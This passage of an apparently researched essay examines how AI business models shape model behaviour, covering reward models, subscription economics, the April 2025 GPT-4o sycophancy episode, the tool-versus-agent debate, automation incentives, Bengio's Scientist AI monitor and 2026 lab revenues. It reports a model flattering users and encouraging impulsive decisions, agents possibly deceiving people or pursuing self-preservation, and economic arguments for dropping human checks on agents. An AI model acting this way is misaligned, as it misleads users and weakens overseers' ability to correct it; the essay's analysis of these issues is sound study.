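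For more than a decade, both companies could pay for AI out of advertising profits and decide for themselves how long to wait for a return. They now depend partly on investors, who may be less patient. Alphabet also sells AI and computing power directly. Its cloud revenue rose by $15.6 billion from the same quarter of 2025, about twice the $7.8 billion increase in advertising. Meta earned only $1.5 billion from sources other than advertising, so its AI spending still depends on what advertisers will pay to reach people looking at its feeds.

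## What chat subscriptions rewarded

ChatGPT's subscribers pay for the model's answers, so their preferences can affect its behaviour much more directly than those of gamers and advertisers, who funded AI research by buying other products. How OpenAI charges subscribers also affects which uses are profitable.

### From text predictor to assistant

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, predicts how a text will continue, so typing in a question does not always produce an answer. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the model may continue with a question about candle wax, because many web pages list questions one after another.

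*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which tries to do what the user asks. People first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model trained on them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings, a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then:

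p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability p that the person prefers A is 73 per cent. If the person then chooses A, training moves the scores further apart. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, so people's ratings changed what the model wrote. Google's ad system used the same kind of formula to predict clicks, but its predictions only helped to choose between ads that advertisers had already written.

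Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. The small model's success mattered commercially because the computation needed for each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

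Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI tested InstructGPT on requests from customers already using its models, although hired labellers rated the answers. All the InstructGPT models kept GPT-3's architecture, so the new training changed how the neural network behaved but not the type of AI it was.

### The $20 plan

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to BNN Bloomberg, it attracted a million users within days, and the traffic often overloaded it. In January 2023, Hetzner (2023) described a paid plan as OpenAI's response to the cost of running the service. The first subscribers paid $20 a month, largely for access at busy times and faster answers, and also got early use of new features (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023).

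ChatGPT brought in $700 million in 2023. OpenAI expected it to bring in $2.7 billion in 2024, out of total revenue of $3.7 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted by Simon Willison (2024). In October 2024 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that about 75 per cent of the company's revenue came from consumer subscriptions (Ghaffary and Ludlow 2024). ChatGPT then had 250 million weekly users, and 5 to 6 per cent of free users went on to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Subscriptions Account for 75% of OpenAI's Revenue*.

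Ground News' *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion in 2025* reports that about 35 million people had paid plans by mid-2025. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $8.4 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which The Daily Upside puts at $13.1 billion. The estimate is rough because the number of subscribers changed during the year and some paid other prices. It suggests that subscriptions still provided most of the revenue, though more than half has since come from businesses, according to the investment-research site Sacra.

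The table shows OpenAI's available computing power and its run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The figures come from Friar, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*.

| Year | Run rate | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 gigawatts |

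Friar argued that revenue follows computing power, because OpenAI can serve more customers when it has more chips. The numbers are equally consistent with rising sales persuading investors to pay for chips. According to Ground News, OpenAI was reportedly burning more than $17 billion a year, so subscriptions were far from covering its costs. They helped research partly by showing investors that people would pay.

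### Flat fees and usage prices

Under a flat fee F, the company's monthly profit on a subscriber who asks for q answers, each costing c, is:

profit = F − cq

ChatGPT Plus still cost $20 a month in 2026, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. If each answer cost the company one cent, a subscriber who asked 300 questions a month would cost $3 and bring in a $17 profit, while one who asked 3,000 would cost $30 and cause a $10 loss.

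If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months. One who asks 300 questions a month is then worth 20 × $17 = $340. Cutting cancellations by a fifth, to 4 per cent, lengthens the average stay to 25 months and adds $85, while cutting the cost of an answer by a fifth adds only $12. The company therefore gains much more by keeping ordinary subscribers than by making their answers cheaper.

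Free users make cheap answers more important. Suppose one user in 20 pays $20 a month, and the other 19 each ask 100 questions a month. Answering the free users costs $19 and answering the subscriber costs $3, so the company loses $2 a month on the group. Cutting the cost of an answer by a fifth turns that loss into a profit of $2.40.

Any flat-fee subscription can lose money on heavy users. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a Pro plan with unlimited access to its most powerful models for $200 a month (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on Pro because people used it more than expected.

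Software developers usually pay by usage instead, at a price based on the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer takes 2,000 tokens and costs the company one cent, or $5 per million tokens, and the company charges $10 per million. A long job, such as writing and testing a program, might take 2 million tokens. The table compares the monthly profit on the same customer under both kinds of pricing. The $20 subscription fee is real, but the costs and usage prices are invented.

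| Use in a month | Cost to the company | Profit with a $20 flat fee | Profit with usage pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers | $3 | $17 | $3 |
| 300 answers and one long job | $13 | $7 | $13 |
| 300 answers and ten long jobs | $103 | −$83 | $103 |

A company that charges flat fees therefore has a reason to build a model that people like to talk to and that answers briefly, while one that charges for use has a reason to build a model that can work for hours. But usage pricing does not make every long run profitable, because customers who pay for each token will leave if the result isn't worth more to them than the bill, or if a rival does the job with fewer tokens.

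OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that when useful intelligence becomes cheaper, more work becomes worth doing. A company that charges by usage earns more revenue from that extra work, while one that charges a flat fee spends part of its cost savings on it.

In practice OpenAI combines the two. Plus has usage limits, and subscribers who need more can buy credits or a more expensive plan. In November 2026 OpenAI found that it had mistakenly given most users a discount on its new GPT-6.2 models. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that, after correcting this, OpenAI told subscribers they would reach their limits 40 per cent faster on one model, Astra, and 25 per cent faster on another, Sol. Each extra question costs OpenAI money until a subscriber reaches the limit, after which it can bring money in.

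### The update that flattered people

The clearest evidence that users' approval changed a model's behaviour comes from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

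OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

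A small change in the weight given to users' approval can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and even though nobody has asked for flattery, training makes it more common.

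Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

This shows that training on approval can produce flattery, but it is weaker evidence about revenue, because users can give a thumbs-up without buying anything. OpenAI also withdrew the update even though people in the trial had liked it. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A company that charges by the month cares more about whether people are still subscribing next year, and flattery might make that less likely.

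In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

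Willingness to use a product again is close to what a subscription business needs, so longer-term measures may not remove the incentive to flatter. However, the study recorded what people said they would do, not whether they renewed a subscription. Anyone could also download some of the 11 models, so subscription revenue cannot be the only cause of the flattery. Training on human ratings is a more likely cause, since companies with very different ways of making money all use it.

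### Whether the design came first

ChatGPT's history can also support the view that revenue followed the design. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes that the company launched ChatGPT to learn what people would do with the technology, and that use followed "on a scale that no one predicted". OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says the company was "shocked" by how quickly people adopted it.

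The timing supports this account, though companies like to tell such stories about their successes. OpenAI had published the InstructGPT method months before ChatGPT, and it announced a subscription price only after the free version had overloaded its computers. Subscriptions therefore could not have led OpenAI to build the first chat assistant. Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022, far less than the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest in January 2023.

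OpenAI was nevertheless already a business with customers, and it used their requests in testing InstructGPT. Once ChatGPT had subscribers, revenue gave the company a strong reason to keep improving a product it might otherwise have treated as a demonstration. The GPT-4o update came more than two years later, when hundreds of millions of people were giving feedback. Revenue therefore helped make chat the main way OpenAI sold AI, though it was probably not why the company first built a chat assistant. The users whom chat attracted then influenced how later versions behaved.

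### Advertising inside the assistant

Most ChatGPT users have never paid, and OpenAI has looked for other ways to earn money from them. It introduced a cheaper plan, Go, in India in August 2025 and extended it worldwide in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). It then began testing advertisements in the free version and in Go, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports.

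ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to $1 billion in August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though the last figure may only reflect holiday shopping. Even $3 billion is only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's total annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and Google's parent company takes in that much from advertising every three and a half days.

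OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Even annualized revenue of $1 billion from January to August and $3 billion from September to December would have produced only about $1.7 billion for the year, and the actual rates were lower for most of that time.

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from free users. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. If an answer costs one cent, as in the earlier example, OpenAI would have covered its costs at $60 by showing one ad for every six answers. At $25 it needs two ads for every five. If it shows ads more often than that, it earns more when a free user talks for longer, whereas a subscriber without ads who talks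 for longer costs it more. OpenAI then has a reason to keep free users talking, just as YouTube and Facebook have a reason to keep people watching.

In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or other results, which favours conversations about things people might buy. The system chooses ads using the current conversation and, where the user's settings and country allow, earlier activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that ads are separate from the answers and do not influence them. It also states that OpenAI's measures of trust have remained strong, but gives no figures. Outsiders could partly test whether ads influence answers by comparing how the free, ad-supported version and an ad-free version of the same model answer the same shopping questions. That would not reveal whether OpenAI had trained the model to keep all its users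 talking for longer.

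## The arguments over whether markets favour agents

A chat assistant leaves its user to act on the answer. Since 2012, writers on AI safety have argued about whether such systems can survive competition from agents, which take actions themselves. Economists similarly disagree about whether companies have too much incentive to replace workers and too little to help them.

### Karnofsky's proposal

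The Singularity Institute expected a very capable AI to pursue some overall goal, and wanted to develop a theory of how to make that goal safe. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, replied that such an AI could instead be a tool that only displays its calculations, with no goal to pursue and no reason to trick anyone. He thought this should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, because nearly all software already ran this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each.

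Some people had told Karnofsky that an AI would become an agent as it rewrote its own code. He answered that its developers could let it improve for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others thought a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next.

They had also told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He called this shortsighted greed and suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was arguing that tools are possible and safer, so he did not explain why a company would keep selling a tool if its customers preferred an agent.

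### The cost of keeping a person involved

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argued that competition would lead agent AIs to displace tool AIs. The economic part of the argument is that customers want results, and advice is only a substitute. For example, someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather get to the destination without having to drive.

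Requiring a person to approve each job also limits how much a faster AI can help. Suppose an AI works on a job for 50 minutes and a person then checks the result for 10. The table shows what happens as the AI gets faster.

| AI's working time | Total with the check | Total without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times as fast |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times as fast |
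| 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 times as fast |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

Human involvement can also start to make results worse. In advanced chess, players may consult a program during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

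Few jobs depend on speed as much as trading does. A company can hire ten people to check ten jobs at once, so its main expense is their wages. It saves money by dropping the check if:

h > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here h is the cost of checking one job, p₁ is the chance of a serious mistake without the check, p₀ is the chance with it, and L is the average loss from a mistake. Suppose a check costs $10 and reduces the chance of a mistake from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a mistake costs $500, the check prevents an average loss of $5 and the company should drop it, but the check is worth keeping if a mistake costs $5,000, because it then prevents an average loss of $50.

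Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many agents failing together may slow or stop their adoption, but expects the commercial pressure to continue. A company counts only the losses it bears itself, so if its agent's mistakes mostly harm other people, it will stop checking the agent too early.

The Singularity Institute's successor organisation now gives a similar explanation. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

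### Whether acting makes AI more capable

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at the tasks tools are meant for, such as predicting and advising. An agent can always choose to just answer, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps.

A program that can act has the advantage of choosing what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. Given results for randomly chosen temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to find the answer to within about a degree. If it can choose its own tests, it can start at 500 degrees and then try 250 or 750, depending on the result. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten are enough. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed for a permitted error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when the examples are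 random, but only to log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict moves from human games, then played against itself. According to Gwern, self-play raised it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

AlphaGo, however, needed to act only while it was learning. The finished program could recommend a move and let a person decide whether to play it, as chess programs do for people studying their own games. Much of Gwern's other evidence also concerns choices made inside the program or during its training, such as which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a question. This evidence is a good reason to train AI by letting it act, but a company could do that and still sell the result as a tool.

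Selling an agent has one advantage for later training. An agent that fixes a customer's program can check whether the tests pass, whereas a system that only gives advice may never receive feedback on whether the advice worked.

### Drexler's services and Barak's forklift

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general capability does not require a general agent. He pictured many AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources, that together could do whatever people needed, including developing new services. To fix an online shop that charges tax twice, one service might find the fault, another write the correction and another test it, each stopping when its part was done. In Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

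Drexler takes worries about agents seriously. He has written that their importance is "assumed, not debated", in a passage quoted in the forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. The post's author thinks that people who could build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

Someone or something also has to choose the services and decide when the job is finished. If a person does this, the customer still pays for that person's time, and a program that does it is close to being an agent. Drexler therefore has a good answer to the claim that general AI must be a single agent with its own goal, but a weaker one to Gwern's point about the cost of human supervision.

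The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered Gwern more directly. He agrees that companies will build useful agents, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He thinks tools and agents specialise and need not compete. He argues that the most effective way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. Barak calls such a model an "intelligence forklift" because it does the heavy lifting for whatever product a company builds on it. He attributes 99.9 per cent of the computation in GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to this stage and the rest to turning the model into a chatbot.

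If Barak is right, whether the money comes from chat or from agents matters less to research, because both would pay for the same kind of predictor. But his figure describes a 2022 model, and laboratories have since put a much larger share of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The predictor also may not be purely a tool. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although it had only learned to continue text.

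### Why companies may automate too much

Gwern writes that autonomous agents are what "we and the free market want". Some economists deny that markets always produce the technology people want. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that developers were putting too much effort into automating existing tasks and too little into creating new ones for people to do. They were especially concerned about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but raise productivity very little.

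In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece. People would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and horse-drawn carts, but their health and living standards would have remained far below today's, because most of the gains since then have come from new goods and services. About 60 per cent of workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

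Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why automation is still attractive. A manager can automate one task and measure the saving, whereas a new product may require reorganising the whole business. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that those abilities are possible. Investors like companies that can grow without hiring.

Anything that pushes companies towards automation probably helps to sell agents, because it is easier to replace a worker with a system that finishes whole jobs than with one that gives advice. But automation and agents are different things, since a self-checkout machine replaces cashiers without being an agent, and a programmer can use an agent to take on more work.

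### How taxes affect the choice

Taxes may push companies toward automation. Brynjolfsson compares two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the firm with employees also generates payroll and income taxes. This shows what the government loses, but not why the owners would prefer automation, since they make the same profit either way. Explaining that requires comparing what a worker and a machine cost the company.

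Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective American tax rate on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They found that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms.

Suppose an insurance clerk will retire unless she earns $56,000 a year after tax. If the tax on labour is 30 per cent, employing her costs 56,000/0.7 = $80,000 a year. A program that does the same work costs $150,000 to buy and loses $60,000 of its value each year. The company's investors also want a return of $12,000 a year after tax. If the return is taxed at 5 per cent, it has to be 12,000/0.95 = $12,632 before tax.

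| | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost without taxes | $56,000 | $72,000 |
| Annual cost with taxes | $80,000 | $72,632 |

The company saves $7,368 a year by buying the program, even though the clerk would be $16,000 cheaper without taxes. If the tax on the program's return rose to 30 per cent, the company would still buy the program, because at $77,143 it would cost less than the clerk. Cutting the tax on labour to 22 per cent would lead the company to hire the clerk instead, at a cost of $71,795.

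The harm depends on the clerk retiring. If another employer would pay $80,000 for her work, the economy gains when a cheaper program frees her to do it. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, similarly objects that the case against self-checkout machines leaves out the productive things cashiers can do instead. Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that taxing equipment more heavily would slow wage growth.

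The estimated effect of taxes on automation is also modest. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Adopting them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.0 per cent. This suggests that taxes influence decisions about borderline tasks but do not explain most automation.

American policy has since moved further towards low taxes on equipment. One allowance lets companies deduct a share of the price of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. That share was due to shrink to 20 per cent in 2026, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2025). The 2025 tax law permanently restored it to 100 per cent for property acquired after 19 January 2025, as Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*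 explains.

A company that rents an agent and pays by usage doesn't get this allowance, because it buys no equipment. It deducts the bill as an ordinary expense, as it would wages. But the owner of the data centre can claim the allowance on its chips and may pass on some of the saving through lower prices.

### Wage savings and business habits

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give a reason for excessive automation that does not depend on taxes. Workers whose knowledge is hard to replace can earn more than they would elsewhere, so their employer has an incentive to make them replaceable.

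Suppose, leaving taxes aside, that a technician earns $100,000 a year and her work is worth $80,000 to the next-best employer. A system that can do her current job costs $90,000 a year. By replacing her, the company saves $10,000, but the economy spends $90,000 to free up work worth only $80,000 elsewhere. The technician loses $20,000 a year, half of which goes to the company while the rest is wasted.

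AI companies have their own reasons to sell automation. The leading ones already have staff and expertise in it, and start-ups often make what those companies will buy. Automation products are ready to sell, while tools that help workers may take years to develop. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the widespread belief among AI researchers that AGI is the field's highest goal. OpenAI's definition of AGI, autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is close to a definition of automation.

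They propose "pro-worker" AI instead, which makes human skills more valuable, above all by creating new tasks. For example, Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, developed an assistant for its engineers and electricians. It compares information about faulty machinery with past cases and drafts a maintenance report, which an engineer then corrects. Engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time. An assistant like this can be useful even if it makes mistakes, whereas an agent working alone has to be right nearly all the time. That advantage will shrink as agents become more reliable.

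The evidence that the market is failing is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it is anecdotal, and that the market may eventually correct itself if pro-worker tools turn out to be profitable. The economist Joshua Gans complains that after reading their paper he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. A tool that halves the time engineers spend on a report, for example, is hard to classify because it could let them take on harder work or let the company employ fewer of them.

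Acemoglu and colleagues face this difficulty themselves when they compare two apps. One advises cleaners on their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses the other, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that only the intention differs. If so, demand for automation can change how companies use AI, and perhaps what they train it to do, without changing the paradigm.

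A government would also find it hard to favour one use over the other. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions, which no plan from Washington can control. Changing tax rates would avoid part of this problem, because officials would not have to decide which products are pro-worker.

### Scientist AI and its donors

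Yoshua Bengio, who helped persuade CIFAR to start its neural-network programme in 2004, is now trying to build a capable AI that is not an agent. He and his colleagues set out the idea, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation.

Scientist AI is built around a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the available evidence. Its training data distinguish between kinds of statement, so it need not treat a person's claim as a fact. Bengio and his co-authors later argued formally that such a program can predict what an agent will do without being an agent itself, because it does not choose its answers to achieve a goal.

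Scientist AI could help researchers directly, and Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, also wants to use it to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high (SiliconANGLE, 2025). With a limit of 1 per cent, it might let an agent issue a refund but not delete a customer database. Such a check could cost much less than human review. If it worked, Scientist AI might therefore help companies sell agents, as well as offer an alternative to them.

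LawZero depends on donors instead of customers. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that it started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, or about $1.7 million a month, which is less than OpenAI was reportedly burning in cash every day.

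LawZero has since found more support, including a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to back the laboratory, which was raising money to expand to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Canadian public money may support an approach that has no product to sell, as it did with Hinton's work in the 1980s.

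Bengio told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals. Even if he is right, customers might still prefer agents.

### Earning more, being more capable and staying ahead

People who say markets favour agents may mean that agents earn more, that they are more capable, or that an early lead for agents would last. Each of these could be true without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

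Rapidly growing sales of agents in 2026 suggest that agents earn more, but a company can sell a product at a loss or pay for the product's mistakes later. A better test would compare two versions of the same AI system, one that works alone and one that needs a person's approval. If the supervised version remained more profitable after counting wages, refunds and damages, even as the AI became more reliable, that would be strong evidence against the claim that markets favour agents. The evidence would be weaker if the law required supervision, because Gwern already allows for that.

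Researchers could test whether agents are more capable by training two copies of a model further with the same amount of computation, one on fixed examples and the other by acting. They would then ask both copies questions without letting either act. If the copy that had learned by acting did no better on a wide range of subjects, that would count against Gwern's argument about intelligence. If it did better, researchers could then compare an agent working alone with a person using the same system as an adviser. If the person matched the agent's results, that would show that the system needed to act only during training.

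If agents are both more profitable and more capable than tools, they should win even if tools have a head start, so Gwern's argument does not require an early lead to persist. Persistence matters more to the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues, who think automation may stay ahead because of the habits and expertise of the companies that sell it. A rapid move to supervised tools after a change in taxes, or in the law on who pays for an agent's mistakes, would be evidence against their view.

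Investors are willing to fund some alternatives to current AI products. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's start-up raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round to develop AI that copes better with the real world. That is about 34 times what LawZero started with. But LeCun is offering a different route to a commercial product, not a promise to leave every action to people, so his fundraising is weak evidence about the prospects for tools.

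AI companies could switch back from agents to tools fairly cheaply, but their customers may find it harder. A customer that has dismissed the people who checked the work would have to hire and train replacements before it could use a tool again, and by then few people might have the necessary experience.

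## Who pays for agents in 2026, and whether it changes what laboratories build

Anthropic and OpenAI both now earn more from businesses than from individual subscribers, and coding agents account for much of the recent growth. Anthropic's figures are more detailed because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). It brought in $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

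Anthropic divides its revenue into usage charges and fixed subscriptions. The amounts in the table come from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the prospectus by the Chinese technology site 极客公园.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for usage | $3.80 billion | $13.06 billion |
| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion | $3.22 billion |
| Usage as a share of the total | 83% | 80% |

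Individuals provide less than a fifth of revenue, because the subscription line also includes fixed-price plans for companies. Anthropic records the cost of computing power for free users as a sales and marketing expense.

Usage charges are not the same as revenue from agents. A shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on Anthropic's models pays by usage, while a programmer who works with an agent all day may pay a monthly subscription.

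Anthropic released a preview of its main agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude Code plans, writes, tests and corrects programs. A second agent, Claude Cowork, followed in January 2026 and does office work by reading files and operating other applications. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat assistant in September, so that a user can ask a question and then hand over a long job in the same conversation. The merger will make it even harder to separate chat revenue from agent revenue.

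Spending per employee is the best indication of how much agents matter. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent, who did use it, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the agent's heaviest users with ordinary users of everything else. Still, a small number of programmers can bring in more revenue than a large number of office workers.

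The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year also rose, from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic puts its net revenue retention, which excludes individual subscribers, at about 900 per cent, meaning that for every $100 existing customers spent a year earlier, they now spend about $900.

Some customers have found the bills alarming. Speakers in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describe companies whose spending went from nothing to about $10 million because it depended on what each developer ran. Rolfes, one of the speakers, expects Anthropic to start charging for each completed task. Anthropic already advertises lower costs per task, and in its prospectus it puts the saving from Claude Opus 5.5 at about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer who paid $100 for some work would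 then pay $60, and would have to order two-thirds more of it for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same.

### OpenAI's business customers

At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI got about 60 per cent of its revenue from consumers and 40 per cent from businesses, and it expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year. In August, Sarah Friar told shareholders that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

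Reports disagree on how fast OpenAI's consumer and business revenue grew in July. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue rose by 20 per cent and business revenue by 32 per cent. *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* (杨) gives 20 per cent as the growth of the whole company. If each part provided half of the total, consumer revenue would have grown by only about 8 per cent.

The next results support the lower figure. 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and that its business revenue doubled. Second-quarter revenue must therefore have been about $6.7 billion. If half of that came from businesses, doubling it would add about $3.3 billion, the entire increase. The half is a guess, but consumers cannot have contributed much to the increase.

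This is not a measure of agents either, because businesses also buy ordinary chat accounts from OpenAI. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI is promoting Codex, its coding agent, to win business customers from Anthropic.

### Two ways to count a sale

The two companies are hard to compare because they record some sales differently. In September 2026 several news outlets put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. The correct figure was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

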